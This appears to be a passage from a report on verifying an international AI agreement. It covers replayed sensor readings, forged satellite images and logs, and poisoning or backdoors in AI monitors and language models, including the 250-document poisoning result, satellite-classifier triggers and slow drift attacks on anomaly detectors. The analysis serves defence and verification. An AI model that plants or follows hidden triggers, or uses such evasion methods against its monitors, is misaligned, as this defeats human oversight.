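In a working hall, the verifier could use the chips themselves for the test. At a secret time, it might tell the host to make 5,000 chips alternate for ten minutes between running a calculation with random starting numbers and resting. At 1.4 kW per chip, they might draw 7 MW while calculating and half that while resting. The 3.5 MW change would be more than ten times the typical prediction error in the heater example, and an old recording would not show it. Each period of calculation or rest would need to last several minutes so that equipment for smoothing power swings could not hide the change. One test a day would use about 25,000 chip-hours a month, less than 0.1% of the 36 million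 available from 50,000 chips.

The weakness is that the host must know the task to run it. Unless the verifier controlled the meter, the host could then calculate the task's effect on power and add it to old readings. The host could also send the task to other chips, though a short deadline or a task large enough to occupy every declared chip at once would make this harder.

Checking at random times helps the verifier catch a host that replays old readings only occasionally. If the host does this 10% of the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 random checks will fall during a replay.

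If checks follow a fixed schedule, the host could send live readings whenever one was due. Even with random checks, it might pause its secret work and return to live readings once a check began. The deadline for responding should be too short to allow this, but that may be difficult when software can stop a computing job within seconds.

### The rhythm of the grid

Mains electricity alternates at about 50 or 60 cycles a second, depending on the country. The exact frequency varies slightly as supply and demand change, and the variations are almost identical across a grid. A power meter can record them directly, and some audio and video recordings capture them as a faint hum or flicker. Forensic investigators use these variations to date recordings.

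A verifier could keep its own log at an embassy on the same grid and compare it with the host's readings:

mismatch = sum of (frequency in the reading − frequency in the log)²

Genuine readings should have a small mismatch at the claimed time. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings*, found that reliability depends on the length of the recording, the length of the log, the time between measurements and the amount of noise. A verifier only has to check the time the host claims, while an investigator may have to search months of logs. But the verifier would still need a fairly long recording. Garg, Varna and Wu, in *Modeling and Analysis of Electric Network Frequency Signal for Timestamp Verification*, explain that the way operators control a grid makes the variations partly repetitive, so a short stretch may match several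 times.

Frequency matching relies on no secret information, so a host could also get the data needed to fake a match. Heaton notes that second-by-second logs are public for many grids, and a host could measure the current frequency at any socket. It could then replace the old variations in a recording with new ones. Frequency matching would therefore catch a careless replay but not a skilled live imitation. The method would also fail at an honest site running on its own generator.

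### Dummy servers

Checking that a reading is new does not protect against a staged scene. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers containing restricted AI chips to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants displayed thousands of non-working replicas at warehouses where the real servers were supposed to be. The replicas were allegedly there for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and some appeared again for a US government inspection. The defendants are presumed innocent.

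A camera in such a warehouse could have produced fresh, signed and numbered pictures of the replicas, and asking staff to hold up a code would not have exposed the replicas. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether equipment works. A random computing task would be a good way to do this because an empty case cannot return an answer. According to the Department of Justice, surveillance cameras recorded two people preparing some of the replicas, so a verifier with continuous footage might have caught the deception before the inspection.

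### An AI monitor that expects no change

An AI monitor could search years of records for repeats that no inspector would remember. A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes produces 52,560 pictures a year, which form about 1.4 billion possible pairs. A computer can reduce each picture to a short description and quickly find the closest matches. It can also look for repeated sequences, such as the same shadows and flickers in the same order.

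Comparing so many pairs produces coincidences. Even if only one pair of genuine pictures in a million looked suspiciously similar, the monitor would flag about 1,400 pairs a year for each camera. Comparing longer sequences would reduce this number, since several pictures in a row are less likely to match by chance. A host could add new noise to old pictures. The monitor would then have to search for similar scenes instead of exact copies, and would find more coincidences.

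The greater danger is that the monitor may learn to treat unchanging data as normal. In a storage room where nothing moves for months, almost every training example shows the same scene. A monitor that looks for unusual events could then rate a frozen picture as the least suspicious, much as a constant rotor speed at Natanz would have looked right to an operator.

Plachinda and Reyes (2022), in *Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams*, warn that a state could hide the diversion of material by altering the data sent to AI models that sort through nuclear safeguards records. Some of these models are *digital twins*, simulations of a facility that use its sensor data to predict what should happen next. If a twin continually adjusts to incoming readings, its predictions may follow replayed readings, as those of Mo and Sinopoli's detector do.

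The verifier could reduce this risk by training the monitor to raise an alarm when the effects of random lights or computing tasks are missing. The verifier could also test the monitor by secretly inserting old footage into its own copy of the feed and counting how many replays the monitor finds.

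## Can forged satellite images and facility documents pass as evidence?

A host could pass off genuine old readings as current, or it could submit fake images and documents for things that never existed. Image generators now produce convincing satellite images, and language models can quickly write years of invoices and maintenance logs.

Satellite images could mislead a verifier in three ways. The host could hand over a forgery, for instance to make a building plot look empty. Someone could post a forgery online or sell it through a company that trades in images, and the verifier's analysts could mistake it for a real image. Or the host, or a government with influence over the satellite company, could control which genuine images the verifier sees and how late. Software that detects forgeries can't detect that genuine images were withheld or delayed.

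### Inventing a nuclear power plant

Many current image generators are *diffusion models*. Engineers add random noise to a huge number of captioned pictures and train a model to remove it step by step. The trained model can then turn pure noise into a new picture that fits a written description. Its training pictures will include very few examples of a rare type of site, so a forger would *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little further on a small set of relevant pictures.

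Researchers in Berlin and Princeton generated synthetic satellite images of nuclear power plants, of which there are only about 400 in the world. In *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects*, Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a freely available model, on 202 images of 185 plants. They used written prompts to set the season and the surroundings, such as forest or desert. To control the layout, they built three fictional plants in a game engine and gave the model outlines, sketches or depth maps of them to follow.

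In one test, 447 people rated how realistic the images looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Real images averaged 3.75, and the best fine-tuned generator averaged 3.50 when it used text alone. Adding a layout lowered the averages to between 2.29 and 3.02. In another test, people rated how likely four images from the same generator were to show the same plant. The best method, which didn't use a layout, averaged only 2.9 out of 5.

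The Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality, ranked the generators in almost the opposite order from human ratings. The generator with the highest score, 5.05, tied for the lowest human rating, while real images scored 3.09. A verifier therefore can't rely on such a score to judge how easily a forgery would fool its analysts.

A host would usually want to forge one particular site that the verifier already knows. In *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models*, Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann (2024) came closer to this by fine-tuning a model on variations of a single picture of Neckarwestheim, a German plant. The generated images kept many of the plant's distinctive features while the season, setting and time of day changed. In a separate test with ordinary land-use pictures, four people judged 57% of the best generator's images to be real,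 compared with 75% of the genuine ones.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The raters were not professional image analysts, and the generators could not reliably show exactly the same plant twice. A forger can avoid the second problem by altering one part of a genuine picture. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues made 30 such pictures at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States for *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026). They pasted in random patches or whole objects, such as buildings and helipads, or had a diffusion model paint an object into a chosen spot at the right size in metres. Someone still had to choose a sensible place for each object. The surrounding roads and fields were real, so they would match any other picture of the area.

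In *GDD* (November 2026), Arndt, Dias and colleagues released a much larger collection with fully synthetic images from eight generators. Two of these were versions of FLUX.2, a general-purpose model from 2025 that can produce overhead views without fine-tuning. The researchers write that fake satellite images can now pass visual inspection.

### False pictures from the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran, and forged satellite images soon spread on social media. The Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" pictures of an American radar in Qatar that Iranian drones had supposedly destroyed. According to DW's *Fact check* (2026), the "before" picture was a Google Earth image from February 2025 of a US naval base in Bahrain. In the "after" picture, some of the buildings had changed shape.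 The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that a row of cars stood in the same positions in the real and altered images, and that the forgery drew millions of views. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that Google's detection tool found a hidden watermark that the company's image generators add.

Other forgeries were cruder. A picture of burning oil fields in Qatar still had the visible logo of Google's Gemini model in one corner. An account posing as MizarVision, a Chinese satellite-intelligence company, posted a picture of a Qatari refinery with several nearly identical plumes of smoke. The real company said it had no account on that platform. Another image appeared to show fighter jets that Iran had painted on an airbase as decoys, but Islam, a researcher at the fact-checking group Dismislab, found that it was made with Google's AI tools.

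These cases probably make forgeries look easier to catch than they are. Fact-checkers can report only the ones they notice, and whoever made these was trying to fool the public. In the Bahrain case, fact-checkers could find the original picture online, but a host that altered its own unpublished photograph would leave no public original. It could also use a generator that adds no watermark, so a missing watermark is only weak evidence that an image is genuine.

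Exposing a forgery does not prove that the event it depicts never happened. In the Bahrain case, Iran really had attacked the base, and genuine satellite images showed the damage. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, describes how generative AI also lets all sides in a war cast doubt on documented events. A host could similarly dismiss a real picture of an undeclared data centre as an AI fabrication, so the verifier would need to be able to prove where its images came from.

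### Genuine pictures, selected or withheld

Iran also published more than a hundred high-resolution satellite images of damage to US bases. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed 109 of them by comparing them with images from the European Union's Copernicus satellites and, where available, from the American company Planet Labs. Comparisons for another 19 were inconclusive. The newspaper found no manipulation, but a separate search of Planet's images turned up ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's images had left out.

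The low resolution of the Copernicus images also limited the comparison. In the sharpest ordinary ones, each pixel covers ten metres by ten. A new data hall measuring 200 metres by 100 would fill about 200 pixels, but a generator in a shipping container would fill less than one. Such images could confirm that the hall existed, but they could not rule out that someone had added or erased the generator in the image being checked. Evan Hill, one of the Post's reporters, told the Columbia Journalism Review that recent Planet images would have let the team be fully confident in the Iranian ones (*Blind Spots*, 2026).

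Planet was withholding its recent images. The company has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land every day. On 6 March it announced a four-day delay for new images of the Gulf region, and it soon lengthened the delay to 14 days and expanded the area to include all of Iran. On 4 April it told customers that the US government had asked satellite companies to withhold images of the area indefinitely. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reports that Planet lifted its restrictions in early July, after nearly four months, but Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) describes access as only partially restored.

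The stated purpose was to keep Iran from using the images to choose targets. Sam Lair, a nonproliferation researcher, told CJR that a two-week delay would have been enough for that. Investigators did not have the images in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, which one of them, Benjamin Strick, called the most important period for independent checking. They turned instead to free Copernicus images, radar data and pictures from the European company Airbus, which charges a few hundred dollars for each picture.

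The US government has never formally used its legal power to make American satellite companies withhold images, but it has had other ways to limit access. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. In 2026 it asked for voluntary restrictions, and Militarnyi notes that the government is these companies' largest customer.

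This is a serious problem for an AI agreement, because many of the largest AI data centres are in the United States, and the US government would have influence over several companies from which a verifier might want to buy pictures of them. Buying from other countries would help, and a former US official said that foreign competitors quickly offered images of the places that American companies had stopped showing. But those suppliers answer to governments too. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, points out that the United Arab Emirates got its radar satellites through a partnership with a Finnish company, and that Pakistan relies on Chinese launches. An AI agreement could forbid members from asking satellite operators to withhold or delay images of data centres, much as New START forbade interference with the other side's satellites.

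### How well software detects forgeries

Arndt and colleagues trained five detectors on part of their November collection. They then tested the detectors on the kinds of material used in training, on fakes from generators not represented in the training data, and on genuine images from sources that were also absent from it.

| Detector | Fakes caught, familiar generators | Fakes caught, new generators | Genuine images accepted, familiar sources | Genuine images accepted, new sources |
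|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 79% | 99% | 82% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 72% | 99% | 93% |
| SimLBR | 95% | 78% | 93% | 79% |
| Co-Spy | 100% | 83% | 90% | 54% |
| UnivFD | 75% | 72% | 55% | 68% |

The two best detectors were almost perfect on familiar material, but missed between a fifth and almost a third of the fakes from new generators. A host would presumably use a generator that the verifier had not seen. Most of the detectors also flagged more genuine images as fake when the images came from new sources, and Co-Spy rejected almost half of them. A verifier that had to switch satellite companies during a crisis could therefore face many more false alarms.

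Suppose a verifier receives 1,000 images from a new source and ten of them are forgeries by an unfamiliar generator. At the rates in the table, DINOv3-sup would catch about seven of the ten but also flag about 69 of the 990 genuine images, so only about one alarm in eleven would be correct. A host could also test its forgeries on public detectors before submitting them. If each forgery had an independent 28% chance of passing, a host that made five versions would have an 81% chance that at least one would pass.

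It is harder still to find which part of an image someone has altered. Researchers usually measure this with an *F1 score*:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that someone altered, and recall is the share of altered pixels that the software flagged. If someone alters 1,000 pixels and the software flags 800 of them along with 200 unaltered ones, precision, recall and the F1 score are all 0.8.

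After training on altered satellite images similar to those in an older set, a leading program called TruFor scored 0.95 on that set but 0.27 on the new collection. After training on the new collection, it scored about 0.80 on it and 0.41 on the older set. The hardest alterations to find included objects copied from elsewhere in the same picture and pictures completely regenerated by a diffusion model. The 0.80 may be optimistic for a real inspection, because all the AI-made alterations came from one model and the researchers had no separate test for unfamiliar kinds of alteration.

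### Checks that do not require spotting a fake

A verifier can avoid much of this problem by ordering its own images. It could order images of many sites at once, so that neither the operator nor its government could easily tell which one it wanted to check.

Like the IAEA's newer cameras, the satellite could also sign each image before sending it to the ground. But operators normally correct the geometry and colours of satellite images afterwards, which would invalidate the signature. The operator would therefore have to keep the signed raw data and a record of every later step, so that an analyst could repeat the processing and check that it produced the same picture.

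A second image from an operator in another country protects against dishonesty by the first operator. Radar is especially useful because it records how surfaces reflect radio waves. To erase a building from both images, a forger would need access to both operators' files and would have to alter the photograph and the radar image in different ways. If both images are sharp enough and were taken at about the same time, a disagreement between them is a reason to investigate even when neither looks fake.

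Analysts can also use shadows to check an image's date:

shadow length = height of building / tan(height of the sun in degrees)

Shadow lengths can reveal a false date on a satellite image. At a latitude of 52° north, the midday sun stands about 61° above the horizon on 21 June and 15° on 21 December, so a 20-metre building casts a midday shadow of about 11 metres in June and 77 metres in December. If the host supplied a picture dated December in which that building had an 11-metre shadow, the date would be wrong. Shadows can't distinguish late April from late August, when the sun reaches almost the same height, but the appearance of crops and trees might.

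The orbits of commercial satellites are public, so an analyst can calculate whether the satellite named as an image's source was in view of the site at the stated time. The orbit also shows the direction from which the satellite would have taken the picture, and so which way tall buildings should appear to lean. Weather records or another satellite's image may show that cloud covered the site that day. These checks work best against wrong dates and wholly invented scenes. A genuine picture from the right day with one building painted out would pass most of them, although the forger would also have to remove the building's shadow.

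### Why tidy documents prove little

An AI-generated picture presented as a photograph is false, but an AI-written maintenance log may be true, since honest companies use language models to write up repairs, translate manuals and draft invoices. Even a flawless detector of AI-written text would therefore not show whether a repair took place.

Inspectors used to learn something from the quality of the paperwork. Forging several years of records took many hours, and people made mistakes. Iraq, for example, had to admit that it had "recreated" its delivery documents for growth medium. The value of good paperwork as evidence depends on how much easier it is for an honest host to produce:

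odds of cheating after seeing the records = odds before × (chance that a cheat has such records / chance that an honest host does)

Suppose 95% of honest hosts but only 20% of cheats could once produce five years of tidy, consistent logs. Seeing such logs would have cut the odds of cheating to about a fifth of what they were. If language models allow 95% of cheats to produce them too, seeing the logs would no longer change those odds. Tidy logs could even count slightly against a host, because real technicians forget entries and copy serial numbers wrongly. But inspectors can't treat untidiness as a sign of honesty either, because cheats can use a language model to add plausible mistakes.

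### Asking the other party

A treaty inspector can check a facility's invoices against the copies its suppliers keep. Financial auditors do something similar when they ask a bank or customer to confirm a company's figures, but the confirmation can also be forged. In December 2003 it emerged that a Bank of America account supposedly holding €3.95 billion for a subsidiary of the Italian dairy company Parmalat did not exist. The subsidiary's auditors had relied on a forged bank confirmation. An inspector should therefore contact suppliers directly, using contact details from a source other than the host's documents.

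Checking a host's records with the manufacturer tests whether they are correct, but not whether they are complete. In the earlier example, a host declared 50,000 accelerators and hid another 21,000. Every invoice for the 50,000 could be genuine, so the inspector could confirm them all and find nothing wrong. To test for completeness, the inspector could instead pick serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's sales list and look for them in the host's declaration. About 30% would be missing, so checking just ten would give a 97% chance of finding at least one undeclared accelerator.

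The manufacturer's list is less useful if the host bought chips through front companies, because it would show other buyers. Utility bills and staff lists usually come from organisations under the host's authority, but the inspector can compare them with foreign suppliers' records. If one accelerator in twenty needed a replacement part each year, 71,000 accelerators would need about 3,550 parts and 50,000 would need 2,500. A foreign supplier's delivery records could show the difference even if the repair log and staff list matched the declaration.

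### Records committed in advance

An agreement could also let the verifier check a host's promise not to rewrite its records. The host would send the verifier a hash of its logs at the end of each day. Months later, the verifier would choose a day, ask for that day's logs and check them against the hash.

The host should add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and reveal that number only when it reveals the record. Otherwise the verifier could work out short records by guessing. A power reading between 0 and 200 MW with three decimal places has only 200,001 possible values, and a laptop could hash them all almost instantly.

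To prove one repair without revealing a whole day's logs, the host could hash each record, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remained. This *Merkle tree* would let the host reveal one record out of a million and prove with about 20 hashes that it belonged to the original set. The agreement should allow only one commitment per site per day, because a host that sent several could later choose the most convenient version. The agreement should also treat a refusal to produce the logs as a breach.

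A commitment does not guarantee that a record is true, because a host could keep two sets of books, as the Soviet whaling fleets did, and commit to the false one every evening. But it would have to do so before it knew what other evidence the verifier might find. Suppose the false log shows no deliveries on 12 March, and in June the verifier buys an archived satellite image from that day of lorries unloading transformers at the site. The host can no longer add the delivery to the log.

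### Asking the people named in the records

Interviews can test details that a forger did not think to write down. If a log states that two technicians replaced a pump bearing in May, an inspector can interview them separately and ask what they had to move to reach the pump, or who signed for the part. If the inspector asks six such questions, each with five equally plausible answers, two people who invented their answers independently would agree on all six once in 15,625 times.

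Real witnesses forget, so inspectors should respond to a few contradictions with more questions before they make an accusation. A host could also use a language model to predict the inspectors' questions when it coaches its staff. Inspectors should therefore hold the interviews in person, without phones or earpieces, and choose the people and the log entries at short notice. They can then ask the technicians to open the pump, and compare the serial number on the bearing with the manufacturer's delivery record.

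## Could a state shape a monitor's training data over many years?

A forged image or maintenance log can do wider damage if the verifier also uses it to train an AI monitor. A host that expected this might supply misleading examples for years before it began any secret work. There is no public record of a state doing this to a treaty monitor. The available evidence comes from experiments on other AI systems and from studies of government propaganda in the text that chatbots learn from.

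### Three aims

A host could try to make the monitor less accurate in general, for instance by supplying many wrongly labelled pictures. The verifier could easily notice this by testing the monitor on pictures the verifier had labelled, but the attack might still help the host by discrediting the monitor. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes attackers who send junk data to cause so many false alarms that the operator turns the system off.

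A host with a particular site to hide would prefer a monitor that misses one kind of site, such as data centres in converted factories, but works well on everything else. If these data centres made up 2% of the verifier's test pictures, missing all of them would lower overall accuracy by only two percentage points. The verifier could find the weakness by testing each kind of site separately, but it would need enough reliable examples of each.

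A backdoor is harder to find. The monitor makes the mistake only when the input contains a chosen feature, called a *trigger*, such as a certain pattern on a roof. Ordinary test pictures don't contain the trigger, so the monitor passes the tests. A backdoor would also let the host decide later which sites to hide.

### Four channels

| Channel | What the host could do | Would the data be false? |
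|---|---|---|
| Declared records | Send years of power readings or job logs that make one kind of activity look ordinary | Not necessarily |
| Labels that the host confirms | Say that a building or a computing job is something else | Yes |
| Open maps and text | Have agencies, companies and news outlets describe sites misleadingly online | Often, but a selection of true reports could also mislead |
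| Real scenes | Build its declared sites so that they look different from its secret ones | No |

Tampering with training data is hardest to police when a state changes the real scenes being photographed. Suppose a host puts large cooling units on the roof of every data centre it declares, and the verifier trains its monitor on pictures of these sites. The monitor may learn to recognise data centres by the units, and could then mistake a secret one cooled with river water for a warehouse. Every picture would be genuine and every label correct, so signatures and seals would not help. The host could also say, perhaps truthfully, that rooftop cooling was its standard design.

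### A tiny share of the data, a large share of what matters

Suppose a verifier trains its monitor on a million satellite images, mostly of farms, roads and houses. Only 500 of them show labelled data centres, and the host supplied 150 of those. These figures are assumed, but they show how misleading an overall percentage can be:

share of all images = 150 / 1,000,000 = 0.015%

share of data-centre images = 150 / 500 = 30%

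The host's share could be even larger for a rare kind of site. If 20 of the 500 images showed data centres in converted factories and the host supplied 15 of those 20, its share would be 75%.

Web text has the same uneven pattern. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched large public collections of training text for pages from state media, a category that includes independent public broadcasters. These pages made up 0.19% of the English text from 2025, but 17.8% of the text in Uyghur. About three-fifths of the Uyghur pages came from outlets where a government controls the editorial line.

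A host's share can also grow without any effort by the host. Among the English state-media pages, the proportion from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last sharp rise mainly to independent broadcasters starting to block the programs that collect web pages. These figures use 2025 ratings of the outlets for every year, but 2022 ratings also give a large rise, from 33% to 82%. Something similar could happen to a treaty monitor's training data. If other states withdrew 200 of their 350 data-centre images for security reasons, the host's share would rise from 30% to 50%.

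### When 250 documents were enough

Planting a backdoor may not even require a large share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs a certain percentage of a language model's training text or just a certain number of documents. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Larger models usually need more text, so the largest were trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

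The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where poisoned examples taught a model to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

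A plausible reason is that the clean examples never contained the trigger, so nothing in them contradicted the backdoor. If so, a verifier could not dilute a backdoor by adding more honest data. A blind spot should be easier to dilute. If the host labelled its converted factories as warehouses, correctly labelled images of converted factories from other countries would counteract those labels. The host's share of the examples would then matter more than how many it supplied. Souly and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

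Their figure of 250 poisoned documents also can't be assumed to apply to a treaty monitor, which might classify images or power records instead of writing text. The researchers could put whatever they liked in those documents, and they only trained the model to produce gibberish, which is a crude form of misbehaviour. In another test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The team did not test whether backdoors would survive the safety training that companies give models before release.

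### Backdoors in satellite-image classifiers

Experiments on satellite and aerial images come closer to a treaty monitor's work. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, used two public collections of pictures labelled with categories such as "river", "car park" and "storage tanks". They blended a faint pattern into 30% of the training pictures (315 in the smaller collection and 1,500 in the larger) and gave each of these a wrong label.

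They then trained four kinds of neural network on each collection. When test pictures contained their best trigger for this task, the networks misclassified 88–92% of them in the smaller collection and 97–98% in the larger. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 3.4 percentage points. Any wrong answer counted as a success, which is a reasonable measure here because any wrong label would help a host hide a data centre.

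Brewer, Lin and Runfola (2022), in *Susceptibility & defense of satellite image-trained convolutional networks to backdoor attacks*, got less consistent results with a simpler trigger, a visible white square. The attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100%, depending largely on which categories they tried to make the network confuse. They also tested two defences that check for unusual activity inside the network and found them generally ineffective.

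Both teams let the attacker change the image files and the labels, and digitally add the same trigger to the test pictures. A host could do none of these things if the verifier ordered and labelled its own satellite images. The host would have to build its trigger on the ground, where it would look different as the season, the angle of the sun and the satellite's position changed. Dräger and colleagues did not test such a trigger. A host would also find the laboratory's 30% share much harder to reach, because it was a share of the whole training set. The host in the example above supplied 30% of the data-centre images but only 0.015% of the total.

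### Looking for a backdoor in a finished monitor

A verifier that suspected a backdoor could examine the trained monitor. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, worked on this problem from 2020 through its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

*Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has similar models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. *Trigger inversion* works backwards to find an input pattern that makes the model fail. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the test models grew larger. Methods developed for images often failed on text, and adapting them took a lot of work.

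These results are fairly encouraging for a small monitor with one narrow task, which the verifier could compare with clean versions it trains itself. The results are much less encouraging for a monitor built on a large language model. Reese and colleagues consider detecting backdoors in such models an unsolved problem, and they found no reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance.

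Finding a trigger would not prove that the host had planted it. The programme found that models can develop similar weaknesses without anyone planting them when they learn a false shortcut, such as using grass to identify cows. A monitor that relied on rooftop cooling units would have such a weakness. The verifier might be unable to tell whether the host had designed its buildings to cause the weakness or had chosen rooftop cooling for convenience.

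TrojAI focused on organisations that receive a finished model and cannot see how its developers trained it. A verifier that trained its own monitor could also search the training data for the examples that caused the error. If it started from another organisation's model, it would also be unable to see how that model was trained.

### Propaganda in training text

A monitor that reads news reports, company websites and planning documents would probably use a language model, and governments already influence the text these models learn from. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a large collection of Chinese web text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found long matching passages in 1.64% of the documents overall, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

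The researchers then further trained Llama 2 13B, a freely available model, on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect, so the scripting accounted for only part of the change.

This is good evidence that a state can change a model's answers through text it spreads for other reasons. Waight and colleagues think the influence on commercial models has so far been indirect and unintentional. A favourable opinion of a government is also very different from a specific error about one factory. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, which may worry a verifier more, because a filter that blocked official websites would miss most of the copied text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how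 the developers of a multilingual model filtered Russian-language pages by topic as well. A verifier could do the same, but would risk discarding accurate local reports.

### The dispute over the "Pravda" websites

Russia may have tried to influence chatbots. The Moscow-based Pravda network has about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers. In March, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots had repeated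 the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes that interpretation. Its researchers, working from two cities, asked four chatbots the same 13 questions repeatedly and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all of those citations came in response to questions about obscure claims that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers call this lack of coverage a *data void* and think it explains the results better than successful manipulation does. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that identified it as disinformation. They acknowledge that their own study was small and preliminary.

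A later test shows how much the choice of questions matters. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models only on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of its 128 relevant answers. When they repeated a claim, Claude Sonnet 5 also flagged or contradicted it 60% of the time, and Mistral Large 20% of the time.

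The figures of 5%, 33% and 70% therefore don't measure the same thing. Most of them are also weak evidence about training data, because the chatbots could search the web and might have taken a false claim from a page they had just found. Li and colleagues tested this route directly with questions about disputed territories. When they gave models articles from a country's state media to consult, the answers moved towards that country's claims.

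The evidence of intent is better. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the documents describe a plan to create about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany to influence search engines and chatbots. The contractor also planned imitations of Wikipedia for Armenia, and at least three appeared before the hosting company blocked them. The documents don't show whether any of this changed a model.

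A treaty monitor that searched the web would be especially exposed to data voids. There may be no independent reporting about an industrial building in a remote province, so local officials and companies could supply everything the monitor found. The host could publish its pages shortly before the monitor searched, without years of preparation.

### Slowly changing what counts as normal

Some monitors keep learning while the verifier uses them. A simple one averages past records and raises an alarm when a new record is too far from the average. The largest distance it accepts is called the *radius*. An attacker can move the average by repeatedly supplying records that are unusual but within the radius.

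Suppose a site's power draw has averaged 70 MW and the radius is 5 MW, so the monitor accepts readings from 65 to 75 MW. To run the site at 85 MW without causing an alarm, the host first has to raise the average to 80 MW, a shift of two radii. It can do this by always reporting 5 MW more than the current average, starting at 75 MW and going higher as the average rises.

If the monitor keeps all its records, each new one has less effect than the last. Kloft and Laskov show that the number of false records needed is at least:

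n × (exp(d) − 1)

Here n is the number of records at the start, d is the shift measured in radii, and exp(d) is 2.718 raised to the power d. For a shift of two radii, exp(2) is about 7.4, so the host needs at least 6.4n records. If the monitor started with a year of readings, the host would need more than six years.

But many monitors use a fixed number of records so that they can adapt to changes. Each new record then replaces an old one and always has the same effect. The number needed is only:

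n × d

A shift of two radii would take 2n records, or two years. Kloft and Laskov derived this rate for a monitor that removes an average record. They got the same result on average for one that removes records at random, and found that removing the oldest record was no safer.

| Shift, in radii | Time needed if the monitor keeps all records | Time needed with a fixed number of records | Share of new records the host would have to exceed, with a fixed number |
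|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | 33% |
| 1 | 1.7 years | 1 year | 50% |
| 2 | 6.4 years | 2 years | 67% |
| 3 | 19.1 years | 3 years | 75% |

The times in the table assume that the monitor started with a year of records, and that the host supplied every new one and knew exactly what the monitor would accept. The last column applies if the monitor combines records from several countries. Honest records then keep pulling the average back. If the host supplies a share s of the new records, it follows from Kloft and Laskov's equations that the shift levels off, on average, at:

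s / (1 − s)

A host that supplied 30% of the records could therefore shift the average by only about 0.43 radii, however long it kept trying. This assumes the monitor keeps accepting all the honest records. If the monitor instead learned what was normal for each site separately, the host would supply all the records for its own sites, and the limit would disappear.

The host might not have to falsify any readings. It could raise the site's real power use by running pointless calculations, like those operators already use to smooth power swings, and later replace those calculations with secret work. The verifier could notice the rise by comparing the latest average power use with the first year's. But an honest host that installed more chips would produce the same rise, so the verifier would still have to find out what the extra power was for.

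Kloft and Laskov analysed a much simpler monitor than a verifier would probably use, and their formulas don't apply directly to a neural network. But a more complex monitor isn't necessarily safer. They also simulated a monitor that replaced whichever old record was most similar to each new one. Its average still moved at a steady rate, and moved faster when each record contained more measurements.

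### What the host could not know in advance

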